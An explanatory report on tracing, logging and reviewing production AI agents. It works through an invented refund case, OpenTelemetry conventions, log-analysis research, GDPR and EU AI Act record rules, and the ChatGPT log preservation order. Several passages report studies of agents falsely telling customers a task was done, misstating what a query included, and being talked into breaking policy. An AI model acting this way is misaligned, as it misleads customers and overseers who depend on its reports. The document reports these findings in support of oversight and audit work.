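# Sampling and tracing in production AI systems: how reviewers reconstruct why a case was handled as it was

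## What is a trace, and what is a reviewer trying to find out?

Many organisations now give routine work to software that uses a language model, a program that reads and writes text, for some of the steps. This software answers customers, checks claims and approves or refuses requests, often without a person looking at each one. Tracing means recording every step the software takes, and sampling means choosing some of those records to review, because a busy system produces more than anyone can read. Together they let people judge afterwards how the system handled its work and try to find out why a particular request ended as it did.

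Most of the vocabulary comes from software engineering. A *case* is one piece of work the system handles from start to outcome, such as one refund request. A *trace* is the linked record of the steps the system took on one run. A *span* is the record of one step, which may be a call to a model, a search, or a tool call (the use of another program). OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, part of the documentation of an open standard for such records, defines a span as having a name, a start and end time, its own identifier, and the identifiers of its trace and its parent, the larger step to which it belongs. The root span has no parent and covers the whole run.

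*Instrumentation* is the code that makes a system produce traces. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, describes it as wrappers, decorators and hooks, which are pieces of code that run around a step and record what happens. Names and parent links in the record follow a fixed format, so a program can count and filter them, but somebody has to read the free text, which includes customers' questions, retrieved documents and the model's messages.

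One case can span several traces. Langfuse's *Tracing*, documentation from a maker of tracing software, describes a support chat in which a customer asks about a double charge, then requests a refund of the duplicate, then asks when the money will arrive. Each message starts a new run with its own trace, and a *session* groups the three traces. A reviewer who opened only the middle trace would see the refund request but not the earlier question about the double charge.

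### A refund request, step by step

Consider an invented online shop whose AI workflow handles 200,000 refund requests a month. A customer asks for a refund 34 days after delivery, and the workflow refuses. The shop's current policy allows 45 days. The trace looks like this:

| Span | Parent | Input | Output | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Handle request | none (root) | Customer's message; order record with delivery date | Refund refused | Unset |
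| 2. Classify request | 1 | Customer's message | "Refund, delivered item" | Unset |
| 3. Retrieve policy | 1 | Search for the refund time limit | Policy text: refunds within 30 days of delivery | Unset |
| 4. Decide | 1 | Message, delivery date, policy text from span 3 | Refuse: 34 days exceeds 30 | Unset |
| 5. Write decision | 1 | Order number, "refused" | Record saved | Unset |
| 6. Send email | 1 | Customer's address, refusal text | Email sent | Unset |

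The retrieval step returned a superseded version of the policy, but every step after that worked correctly. The model compared 34 with 30 and drew the right conclusion from the document it had, the database saved the decision, and the email went out.

The parent links show that five steps belong to one run, but all five have the same parent, so the links don't show how text passed between them. Only the input and output columns show that the text from span 3 went into span 4, which is the connection a reviewer needs.

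### Why error reports miss the mistake

"Unset" in the last column is the default status and means the operation finished without an error. The other two values OpenTelemetry allows are Error, when something went wrong in the operation, and Ok, when a developer has explicitly marked the step as successful. None of the three indicates whether a document was current or a decision was right, so an engineer who searched the month's traces for errors would not find this customer's trace.

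Monitoring tools one level up share this limitation. *FailureAtlas* (2026) points out that common products count a request as a success if the server returns the standard "OK" code within an acceptable time, whatever the reply contains. A well-formed search result can therefore count as a success even if it is out of date. In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026), experimenters planted wrong content of this general kind, and systems with no checking step let it through without flagging it in 13.2% to 17.6% of runs. Adding a checking step reduced the figure to zero, though only on the fault templates in that experiment.

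The status field contains so little because tracing was developed for a different purpose. A single Google search could involve thousands of machines, and an engineer who saw a slow response often could not tell which service was at fault. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes Google's solution. Dapper attached an identifier to a request, passed it along with each call between machines, and assembled the resulting spans into a tree. For privacy, it recorded the names of the calls but not their contents, unless a developer chose to add them. It also traced only a fraction of requests, and its builders found that one in thousands was enough for many uses.

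Those choices suit finding slow components, since a slow component slows many requests. For the refund, the same design would record only six names and six durations, if it kept the trace at all. Sigelman and colleagues warned that even with slowdowns, Dapper could find where one occurred but not always its root cause. A request might be slow only because others were ahead of it in a queue.

A trace's contents matter much more when the chain includes a language model. In an older refund system, a programmer would have written the time limit into the code, and anyone asking why the system refused a refund could have found the line containing the 30. Chase (2026) argues in *In software, the code documents the app. In AI, the traces do* that this no longer works for *agents*, systems in which the model chooses which steps to take. In an agent, Chase argues, the code only connects the pieces,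 the model makes the decisions while running, and the same input can produce a different output next time. Chase's company sells tracing software, but the technical point also holds for the shop, where the 30 arrived as free text in span 3 and appears nowhere in the code.

A trace records what went into the model and what came out, but not the computation in between, so Chase's claim that traces document what an agent did "and why" is too generous. Wang and colleagues conclude more cautiously that detailed logs are not necessarily sufficient evidence.

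AI systems can fail without producing an error message. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system that Wu runs. In one, an error page got into stored data, and the model turned it into a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" that had never happened. The system had 4,286 automated tests, which kept passing through most incidents. People noticed about 70% of the silent failures by reading the output. However, Wu included an incident only if it had a phase in which every automated indicator looked healthy, so the tests were bound to perform badly. The study is good evidence that such failures happen and can last (up to 60 days in this system), but weak evidence about their share of all failures.

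*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measures how often agents tell customers a job is done when it isn't. The study covers 9,876 test conversations in which agents played customer-service staff and a program checked the final state of the database. Agents had said the job was done in 45% of failed airline conversations and 47% of failed retail conversations, or roughly one in ten of all airline and retail conversations. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, they had said so in 3% of failed conversations. Advani sorted the closing messages by their wording, and human labels agreed with that sorting in 91.5% of the 200 conversations checked.

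Unlike the refund error, these false claims don't contradict anything in the shop's trace. When an agent announces a refund it never issued, the trace contains no refund call, so a reader can catch the error by comparing the message with the tool calls.

### The argument for reading logs

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, make the general case against relying on outcomes alone. They discuss benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks whose results usually show only whether an agent passed. People infer from a good score that the agent is capable, useful in real work and safe to deploy. Each inference can be wrong in ways that can't be seen from the score. Agents have found the answers online. A scoring bug in one benchmark understated a model's ability by 16%. Some agents refunded or charged customers more than double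 the correct amount.

Kirgis and colleagues use τ-Bench Airline as their worked example. It is an earlier relative of the tests Advani used, and it requires an agent to follow a policy document while serving a simulated customer. They read the logs of 13 models and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine had an expected answer that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. When they removed the faulty tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent completed on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

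The average doubled from 20.8% of 50 tasks, or about 10.4 tasks, to 40.0% of the remaining 25, or 10 tasks, so agents had almost never passed a faulty task reliably. We would expect this if the tasks were broken. But the selection method also partly explains it, because the search for faults began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, and dropping the hardest tasks raises any average. The main evidence that the tasks were faulty is therefore the manual check of each one, along with another team's earlier reports of many of the same faults.

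Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same, but the logs also showed that simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy roughly four times as often.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) judged that 27% to 78% of apparent successes on the same family of tests, depending on the model and the type of task, hid a violation such as misstating the policy to the customer. Another language model did most of the grading, so the range is less certain than the existence of the problem.

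Kirgis and colleagues consider three objections. The first is that people should simply build better benchmarks, to which they reply that nobody can foresee every shortcut. This objection hardly arises in live use, because real requests have no answer key to repair. The second is that only outcomes matter. This has some force for the shop, which could catch the mistake without opening a trace by comparing every refusal with the current 45-day limit. But it would still have to find out that the refusals were wrong because its search was returning an old document. The third is that nobody can read logs at scale without using models as graders, which brings back the original problem of trust. They reply that spotting one behaviour in a finished log is easier than acting well over thousands of steps. That is plausible, but Advani found that a confident closing message easily sways model graders.

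*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had systems in live or pilot use. Only 31 people answered the question about evaluation methods, and they could choose more than one. About 23 chose human evaluation and 16 chose an *AI judge*, a language model used to grade cases. The paper's summary states that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", but respondents were not asked which method they relied on most. Even if the 31 were a random sample, which they were not, the margin of error would run from about 57% to 86%. The human evaluation category also includes experts who approve an agent's suggestion before anything happens, so the figure doesn't show how many people read traces afterwards.

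Every interviewed team that used an AI judge also had people review cases. Some teams sent experts the judge's low-confidence cases and a random share of its high-confidence ones.

Two larger surveys also suggest that human review is common. *State of Agent Engineering*, from Chase's company LangChain, had 1,340 responses in late 2025 and put human review at 59.8% and step-by-step tracing at 62%. Yaron (2026), in *The 2026 State of AI Engineering*, reported from 1,048 responses that informal "vibe review" was still the most common way to evaluate. None of these surveys shows that people usually use a deliberate method to choose what they read.

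### What the reviewer wants to know

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) lists defining the purpose as the first step of any analysis, and Kirgis and colleagues add that the purpose sets the burden of proof. For a live system, the purpose also determines which cases to read.

If the customer complains, the reviewer is trying to judge one disputed case, and only the trace from that case is useful. A random sample of other traces, however large, cannot replace it.

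Suppose instead that the shop wants to discover its *failure modes*, the specific, recurring ways in which the system handles cases wrongly, such as retrieving a superseded policy. A selection weighted towards complaints, unusual traces and refusals close to a time limit is then an advantage, because one clear instance is enough to establish that a failure mode exists. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that deletes databases. Such events are rare enough that a person can weed out the false alarms by hand, so the search should above all avoid missing real cases.

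To estimate the *failure rate*, the share of all cases handled wrongly, the reviewer needs cases chosen at random, with a known probability of inclusion for each. Complaints are a poor basis for this estimate because customers who got their money rarely complain, and customers who believed the refusal email may not complain either. If 40 of 100 complaints turn out to be justified, it does not follow that the shop mishandles 80,000 requests a month.

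The word "why" needs similar care, because it can ask for three different things.

A reviewer may want to know which step and which input led to the outcome. For the refund, the answer is the policy text from span 3. *From Features to Actions* (2026) argues that explaining an agent requires an account of the whole run, whereas older methods explained a single prediction by weighing its inputs. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) also compares the information an agent had with what it did. The shop's model was given a 30-day limit and applied it, so the document search needs fixing. If it had been given the 45-day policy and still refused the refund, the model or its instructions would need fixing.

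"Why" can also mean the reason the system gave, which the reviewer needs to check like any other output. The email cited a 30-day limit, which matches the trace but not the shop's policy. In other cases, the stated reason may not match even the trace. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran a query including trial accounts but stated in its explanation that it had left them out.

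Finally, a reviewer who asks "why" may want to know what would have changed the outcome. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) calls such an answer a counterfactual explanation, which explains a result by presenting an alternative scenario that ends differently. If span 4 had contained the 45-day policy, the model would presumably have approved the refund. The reviewer can't be certain, because the trace records only the run that took place and a model's output can vary. The customer would probably also have got the money by asking four days earlier. Both explanations may be true, and to tell which one points to a fault, the reviewer needs to know the current policy, which appears nowhere in the trace.

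## What must be recorded for a case to be reconstructed later?

The refund trace in the table above is fuller than many real traces because it contains the input and output text of every step. OpenTelemetry's default settings would leave out almost all of that text, so the reviewer would not see the 30-day limit. A useful record has to link the steps of a run and keep enough of their content for a reviewer to reconstruct the case.

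### How a trace is made

When the customer's request arrives, the instrumentation creates a trace identifier, say 7f3a, and opens a root span with its own identifier, 01. The root step then calls the classifier and passes it both identifiers. The classifier's instrumentation opens span 02, copies 7f3a into it and records 01 as its parent. If the policy search runs on another machine, the caller puts the two identifiers in a header, a line of metadata that travels with the request, and the search service reads them from it. Engineers call this passing of identifiers *propagation*.

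Each step sends its span to storage separately. A program later groups the spans that share a trace identifier and uses their parent identifiers to arrange them in a tree.

### What happens when the identifier is lost

Suppose another team runs the policy search, and its code doesn't read the header. The search service still records its work, but it treats every call as the start of a new run, with a new trace identifier and no parent. The refund's trace now has five spans instead of six, but it still looks complete because those five link up correctly.

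A reviewer who suspects a missing search could try to match the two traces by time. The shop's 200,000 requests a month average one every 13 seconds, so the reviewer might find the right search this way on a quiet night, but in a busy hour several searches would overlap. The reviewer couldn't tell them apart by wording either, since they all look for the same refund limit. If the search returned the old policy only some of the time, a wrong match could hide the cause.

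The same gap can occur when one agent hands work to another. Wang and colleagues found that logging methods capture the activity inside one agent well, but are less consistent about what passes between agents. A log must record which agent asked which, and for what, as well as what each agent did. Some systems in their survey do this, including ReDel, which handles agents that create further agents and records the messages between them and how their relationships change.

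Even with perfect propagation, parent links don't show that the policy text passed from the search to the decision. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading agents built on language models, proposes adding links labeled with a relationship. A link might record that a decision used a certain piece of context, that a stored belief came from a certain document, or that one agent delegated a task to another.

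With such a link from the decision to the policy text, the shop could also list every other customer it had refused because of that text, once it knew the document was out of date. Ren and colleagues would mark each link as observed, declared or inferred. This matters here because a link that the software records as it inserts the policy into the model's input is better evidence than one that somebody infers later from similar wording.

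### Recording from inside or outside the software

Most logging methods run inside the agent's software. According to Wang and colleagues, AgentTrace inspects a Python program to find the agent's public methods, then wraps them in code that records their arguments and return values. It also records any reasoning the agent exposes and links events with trace and span identifiers. In the survey's comparison, it covers neither messages between agents nor permissions.

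Code in this position has access to the meaning of a step, so a wrapper around the shop's "Decide" step can record the order number, the version of the instructions and the source of the policy text. But according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), engineers must find suitable places in each new framework to attach the code, translate the framework's operations into standard names, test the result, and maintain the code as the framework changes. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

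The alternative is to intercept the traffic where it leaves the software. AgentSight, another system in the survey, places probes at the encryption layer and in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. It can observe an agent's exchanges with its model, and the agent's effects on the machine, without any change to the agent. AgentSight uses a technique called eBPF. In October, OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0.0 of its own eBPF instrumentation, which traces running Linux applications without changes to their source code. It initially records request rates, errors, delays and the connections between services. These records would help an engineer discover that a policy search was slow, but not that the policy was outdated.

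Interception covers code that nobody remembered to instrument. If an old part of the shop's software sent the customer a second, contradictory email, only the outside record might contain it. However, a probe captures a message going to a model provider without directly identifying it as the decision on a particular refund. Somebody has to match the message to the decision, and Wang and colleagues found few methods that combine both kinds of record. For the refund, reviewers have to rely mostly on the inside record, because the fault lies in the meaning of a document. The outside record is mainly useful for checking that the inside one is complete.

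### The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI

A shop may buy its model from one company and its search from another, and their records are hard to combine if each company uses its own field names. OpenTelemetry therefore publishes *semantic conventions*, which are agreed names and meanings for fields. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers model calls and retrieval, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers whole agent runs. Another span type covers tool calls.

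The conventions assign each field a requirement level. Instrumentation must always fill in required fields. It must fill in conditionally required fields when a stated condition holds, usually that the information is available. Recommended fields should be filled in by default. Opt-in fields stay empty until a developer turns them on.

| Span type | Steps in the refund trace | Main fields | Opt-in fields |
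|---|---|---|---|
| Agent run | 1. Handle request | Agent's name, identifier and version; conversation identifier; data source | Messages; instructions |
| Model call | 2. Classify request; 4. Decide | Provider; model requested; model that replied; settings; amount of text processed; reason the model stopped | Messages in and out; instructions; definitions of available tools |
| Retrieval | 3. Retrieve policy | Data source; provider, where applicable | Search text; documents returned |
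| Tool call | 5. Write decision; 6. Send email | Name of the tool | Arguments of the call |

The last column contains everything a reviewer would want to read. *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026), a developer's guide, explains that a single setting controls content capture and defaults to `NO_CONTENT`. Developers can choose to record content on the spans, in separate event records, or in both. Holloran gives sensible reasons for the default. Prompts contain customers' personal information, they can exceed the size limits of tracing products, and a tracing vendor may control access less strictly than the company does for its own database.

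Under the defaults, the refund trace would show that a search ran against the policy collection and how long it took. It would also show which model ran next, how much text it processed, and that it stopped normally. The trace would not include the 34 or the 30. A reviewer could confirm that the workflow had followed its usual steps, but could not find out why it refused the refund.

### Are the conventions stable?

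Secondary reports disagree about whether these conventions became stable in June 2026, but the project's own pages indicate that they did not. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* listed their status as Development and promised an updated transition plan before anything became stable. The notice that replaced the old pages, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, states only that the conventions now have a separate repository.

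*OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Boyu Wang, 2026), a post on a software vendor's site, says that the conventions moved to a new repository in June and that the repository still had no official release on 21 August. The latest evidence is from 4 December, when Holloran reported that everything in the repository still carried the Development label. A few general fields that the conventions borrow, such as the error type and the server address, were already stable.

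Greptime (2026), a database company's history of the conventions, lists a change in almost every release. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, and version 1.40 added retrieval spans. OpenTelemetry also tells makers of existing instrumentation based on version 1.36 or earlier to keep its default output unchanged. Two parts of the same shop's workflow could therefore use different names for the same thing, and anyone searching old traces for one name would miss the steps recorded under the other. The shop should store the version of the conventions with each trace.

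### What a reviewer needs beyond the defaults

The most important addition is the exact text that the model received. Software assembles this text from the instructions, the customer's message, any earlier conversation and the search results, and may shorten it to fit. Suppose the policy document opened with the old 30-day limit and closed with a note raising it to 45 days. If the software cut off the note, the model would have seen only the old limit, even though the search returned the right document. A log of the search results would look correct, and only the text sent to the model would show the cut. OpenTelemetry requires messages to appear in the order in which the software sent them, but it lets instrumentation filter or truncate them, so the shop has to make sure that its log includes all the text the model received.

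The record of each retrieved document needs a version and dates. The conventions specify only an identifier and a relevance score. If the shop overwrites its refund policy at each revision but keeps the same identifier, the trace won't show which text the search returned. The reviewer also needs to know when each version took effect and when it was replaced, because these dates can reverse the verdict. If the 45-day limit had taken effect the day after the refusal, the refusal would have been correct.

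Some agents also have *memory*, notes they carry from one case to the next. If the shop's agent had read the old policy and saved "refund limit: 30 days", it might refuse later requests without searching, and repairing the search would not help those customers. The reviewer would need to know when the agent wrote the note, what it based the note on, and in which cases it read the note. In their survey, Ren and colleagues found no design that records which later decisions relied on which stored belief.

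For tool calls, the record should include both the arguments and the results. In the refund case, the search query was "the refund time limit", with no filter for documents in force, which may be why the search returned the old version. The results matter because the 34 days compared with the limit depend on a delivery date from the order database, and a wrong date could lead to a wrong refusal even under the right policy.

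The record should include both the model name the shop requested and the one the provider reported. In OpenTelemetry's example, the requested model is `gpt-4` and the reported model is `gpt-4-0613`, a more specific version. Vendors update the models they host, so the same request can later reach a different model. If the shop's refusals suddenly rose, the reported name would help the reviewer judge whether a new model was responsible. The reviewer also needs the settings, such as the temperature, which affects how much the output varies, because rerunning the case under different settings would be a different test.

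The shop's instructions to the model change too. If someone added "apply time limits strictly", the full text in each trace would show the new sentence, but a version number would make it easy to count refusals before and after the change. The agent-run span has a field for the agent's version, but the model-call span has none for the prompt's version, so a developer would have to add it.

Permissions determine what the workflow could read and do at the time. They might explain the refund error. If the account that ran the search had no access to the folder with the new policy, the search could only have returned the old one, and the fix would be to change the account's access. If the workflow had paid out too much, the record of its permissions would show whether it had exceeded its limit.

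Finally, if an employee approved the decision, the record should include who approved it, when, and what was on their screen. Someone who saw only "Refuse: 34 days exceeds 30" could not have noticed that the policy was outdated. Nobody approved the refusal in this example, and the trace should record that explicitly, because an empty field could also mean that an approval wasn't recorded.

Privacy rules limit how much of this content the shop may keep and for how long, but the shop can't simply reconstruct later what it didn't capture at the time. Wang and colleagues describe Watson, a system that infers an agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs. They point out that the result is an inference, which makes it weaker evidence than anything the agent produced during the run.

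### How much do existing systems record?

Wang and colleagues compared 16 of the studies in their survey, those on logging, on ten yes-or-no criteria. Three concern where a method records: across a whole run, at individual calls to models and tools, and in communication between agents or components. Five concern what it records:

- the context of the run, such as the identities and changing states of the agents
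- inputs and results
- measurements such as time and cost
- reasoning that the agent states explicitly
- permissions

The remaining two are recording from inside the software and intercepting what crosses its boundaries. The studies commonly recorded inputs, results, measurements and context. They recorded reasoning and permissions less often, probably because ordinary operation doesn't expose them and a developer has to add them to the record deliberately.

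Ren and colleagues list ten signals and illustrate them with an invented trade. A false headline, "NVDA upgraded", reaches a trading agent on Day 1. The agent stores the belief that the company's outlook is positive, buys shares on Days 3 and 5, and loses money, which prompts a review on Day 9. The table lists the signals from most to least often recorded in studies.

| Signal | What it would show about the trade |
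|---|---|
| Reasoning and confidence | The agent's stated reason for buying, at 90% confidence |
| Time-stamped inputs | The headline, with its feed and arrival time |
| Model version and configuration | The model and prompt versions behind each order |
| Messages between agents | The analyst agent passing the belief to the trader agent |
| Evaluation over time | Earlier predictions at 90% confidence were right 60% of the time |
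| State and memory | The belief, written on Day 1 and read on Days 3 and 5 |
| Order linked to intent | The Day 5 order, tied to the belief and to a check of the agent's trading limits |
| Human intervention | The approval that released the Day 5 order |
| External records | A broker's statement of 2,800 shares, against 3,000 in the agent's books |
| Identical-input replay | The Day 5 decision, run again with and without the headline |

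Stated reasoning is the most common signal and one of the weakest. In the complete record that Ren and colleagues sketch for the Day 5 order, the agent itself reports only its rationale and confidence. Everything else comes from records that the agent cannot change.

They then looked for studies that recorded everything needed to reconstruct one decision, which they defined as five of the signals: time-stamped inputs, reasoning, the link from order to intent, the model version and configuration, and human intervention. No study recorded all five, and the closest four recorded three each. One of those four was Alpha Arena, a contest in which models traded with real money. It recorded the inputs, the reasoning and the link from each order to its justification, but they did not count it as recording the model version or human intervention.

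The evidence for that result is limited. One person did all the coding, often from summaries instead of full papers, and Ren and colleagues call the codes provisional. A signal counted only if a study used it as evidence, so a paper that merely named its model was not counted as recording the version. The studies are also research papers, so the result is weak evidence of what records trading firms keep.

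The paper also gives two versions of its test. The version in the introduction requires a decision's inputs, retrieved context, tool calls, output and human intervention. Of these, only the inputs and the human intervention are among the five signals behind the result. Tool calls are not among the ten coded signals, so the coding cannot show how many studies would pass the introduction's version. That version suits the refund case better, because a reviewer could trace the refusal to the old policy without any stated reasoning from the model, but would need the retrieved text.

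Neither list would guarantee that the shop caught its mistake. Wang and colleagues have no criterion for document version, model version or human approval. Ren and colleagues ask where each input came from and whether it was available at the time, partly because a test on past data is misleading if the agent has information from the future. The 30-day policy would pass that check because it was available when the workflow refused the refund, even though it was no longer in force. The trace would show that it was out of force only if the shop had also recorded the date the 45-day policy replaced it.

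## What do privacy and record-keeping rules require?

To check the refused refund, a reviewer needs the customer's message, the delivery date and everything else the model received. Much of this is personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. If the customer wrote that they missed the deadline because they were in hospital, the trace also contains health data, which has stricter protection.

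In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect only the personal data they need for a given purpose, keep it no longer than necessary, and protect it from unauthorised access. It sets no general time limit for keeping data. These rules push companies towards smaller records that few people can open, whereas reviewers want the whole case available for as long as anyone might dispute it. But the GDPR also gives companies a reason to keep records, because some customers can demand an explanation of an automated decision.

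### What must an explanation contain?

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people see the data a company holds about them. They can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that software makes without real human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Nobody approved the refund refusal, so it meets the first condition. Whether a lost refund is significant enough is less clear.

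The EU Court of Justice ruled on the content of such explanations on 27 February 2025, in Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Telling her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different might be acceptable. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

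Under this ruling, the shop couldn't simply send the customer the trace. But it would need the trace to write the explanation, because one based on its official policy, which allows 45 days, would misdescribe what happened.

The Court's suggested approach could also mislead this customer. The policy text isn't personal data, so an explanation that varied only the customer's own data would mention the four days but not the outdated policy. If the explanation also gave the 30-day limit, the customer could compare it with the published policy and spot the mistake.

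These GDPR rules may change. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary of the July 2026 amendments by the law firm White & Case, notes that separate proposals to amend the GDPR were still under negotiation.

### Which systems does the EU AI Act cover?

The logging duties in the EU AI Act apply only to *high-risk* systems, which fall into two groups. The first is certain regulated products under Annex I and their safety components, such as software in medical devices. The second is the uses listed in Annex III, which cover eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement and essential services, according to *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

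"Essential services" might seem to include shops, but the European Commission's *Essential Services* page describes authorities that grant, refuse or reclaim public benefits. Annex III also covers credit scoring and some insurance decisions. The shop's refund workflow is therefore probably not high-risk, but a benefits office using a similar workflow to decide claims would have to follow these rules:

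| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider (develops the system or has it developed) | Build in automatic logging for the system's lifetime | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Same dates |
| 26 | Deployer (uses the system) | Monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Same dates |
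| 86 | Deployer | Explain certain individual decisions on request | 2 August 2026, with a complication described below |

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 for Annex III and a year later for Annex I. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because technical standards were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* set the new dates and entered into force on 27 July 2026.

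If a system is already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply, the rules cover it only if its design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A benefits office that installed its workflow in mid-2027 and left the design unchanged could therefore run it for about three years without these logging duties.

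### What do the AI Act's logs have to contain?

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, "Record-Keeping", requires logs that help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it after its release, and oversee its operation (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The article doesn't mention prompts, retrieved documents or model versions. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* guide notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record.

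The exception is remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. These systems must log at least when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to each match, and the people who verified the results. This minimum would not let a reviewer check for missed matches, because it doesn't require the system to keep inputs that matched nobody.

The benefits office could reasonably argue that a log must show which rule the model applied, since an outdated rule could wrongly deny someone support. But the office would have to infer this from the purposes in Article 12. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* goes further and argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions is not enough where people and AI work together. In its account, many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which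 these logs don't capture. This is an interpretation of Article 12, whose wording contains no such list.

The retention rule also leaves room for judgment. Article 19, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. *Article 26* on the European Commission's site sets the same minimum for deployers. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law requires.

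Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control. If a software vendor holds the traces, the benefits office's contract should state who keeps them and who can retrieve them. The six-month minimum doesn't justify storing every claimant's message in full, because the July amendments confirm that data protection law applies to personal data processed under the Act.

### When can people demand an explanation under the AI Act?

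*Article 86*, published on the European Commission's site, lets a person affected by a decision ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. It applies when a deployer bases the decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

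Unlike the GDPR provision, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. A claimant could use it even if an official had approved the refusal, and the record would need to separate the system's recommendation from the official's contribution. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

The legislators postponed the sections containing Articles 12, 19 and 26, but Article 86, which is in a different chapter, still applies from 2 August 2026. The right it grants covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so the right may have little practical effect before then.

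*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. By that standard, a benefits office should tell a claimant which rule it applied and which facts it relied on, not just that "an AI system assisted with the assessment".

### What do US bank regulators expect?

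US banks have less specific guidance for systems of this kind. On 17 April 2026, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators, replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on financial models. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI models and traditional statistical models.

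Under the footnote, regulators still expect banks to control their AI agents, using their existing risk management and governance practices to choose suitable controls. Even for the models it covers, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, although regulators can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices. It recommends adequate documentation, ongoing monitoring and comparing model outputs with real outcomes, but it has no equivalent of the AI Act's six-month rule.

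SR 26-2 does not specify which prompts or documents a bank should keep if it uses an agent to decide disputed card charges. In July 2026, the regulators were still planning a request for information on generative and agentic AI, according to the consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

Other financial rules still require records, but not always the ones a reviewer needs. Ren and colleagues point out that existing audit trails for securities trading show what an agent ordered but no longer show why.

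### What happened to ChatGPT's logs?

A court can override a company's normal retention period. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. The newspaper and other publishers later sought ChatGPT conversations as evidence of how often the chatbot reproduced their articles.

On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to delete, which it normally removes within 30 days. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. In October, the court ended the general duty to preserve new logs, effective 26 September, but OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already saved under the order.

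The parties also had to decide how many conversations would be reviewed. OpenAI had stored tens of billions. The publishers first asked for 120 million, and the two sides settled on a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024, with identifying details removed. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample and hand over only conversations related to the publishers' work.

Wang rejected that proposal and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. She reasoned that conversations without the publishers' content could also matter, because they bear on OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. She thought the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting access sufficiently protected users' privacy. Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

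The dispute over search terms matters for measurement as well as privacy. A keyword search could find examples of copied articles, but its matches alone wouldn't show how common copying was among all conversations. Calculating that share also requires a total, which the full random sample provides.

The sample still lacks conversations erased before the preservation order in May 2025, which would normally include any that users deleted in 2023. The publishers suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls were especially likely to delete their chats. If so, even a random sample of the surviving conversations would understate how often people did this.

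### How can a company protect privacy and still review cases?

OpenTelemetry's conventions leave content capture off by default, which protects privacy but makes many cases impossible to explain. Companies can instead capture content but remove some details, restrict access to it, or delete it early, and they often combine these measures.

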